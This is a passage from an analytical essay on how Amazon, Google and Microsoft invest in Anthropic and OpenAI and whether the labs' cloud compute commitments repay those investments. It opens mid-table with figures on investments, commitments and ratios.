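|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | about $18 billion | at least $110 billion | $6.10 | $33 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | about $33 billion | at least $121 billion | $3.70 | $36 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI | up to $50 billion | $138 billion | $2.80 | $41 billion |

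On that assumption, Anthropic's purchases would repay both of its investors over the life of the contracts, even if the shares became worthless. This ignores the cost of waiting up to ten years for the money. OpenAI's purchases would fall about $9 billion short of repaying Amazon's full investment, and $38 billion of them come from a contract signed before Amazon agreed to invest. Amazon must therefore also expect to gain from the shares or from selling OpenAI's products, such as the Frontier platform, so its investment looks more like paying for a particular lab.

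Cloud companies can have reason to pay for customers even when capacity is short. Jassy says customers take new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it, but the labs account for a large part of that demand. Anthropic's ten-year minimum commitment also makes it safer to build data centres that will still need customers in the 2030s, when the shortage may be over.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI gives some support to this. SpaceXAI sells Anthropic computing but is not among the investors that Lichtenberg lists. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there, but after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own shares in Anthropic, got long contracts that it can't easily leave. Investing may therefore have helped them get firmer commitments. It can't be the only way to get them, because AIStockWire counts about $440 billion of non-cancellable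 Anthropic contracts, and those three companies account for only $276 billion.

A cloud company that invests in Anthropic to fill its data centres still depends on the quality of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can promise Amazon $110 billion only because it expects other businesses to keep paying for Claude when cheaper models are available. Investors evidently expect the same. At the offering price, they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which is too much to pay for a company whose product will soon be a commodity.

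The labs need the cloud companies as well. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for its coding and office agents. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft together account for only about 31% of the $895 billion in computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for, by Sean's count, so no single cloud company can cut off its computing supply.

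These four companies and Microsoft make only five cases, and the cases aren't independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, and Amazon invested in OpenAI after Microsoft did. Each knew what the others had paid, and a cloud company may have invested mainly because it feared a competitor would. All five made their choices while computing was scarce and the value of the labs was rising, so their behaviour doesn't show which of these payments a platform would keep making in a slump.
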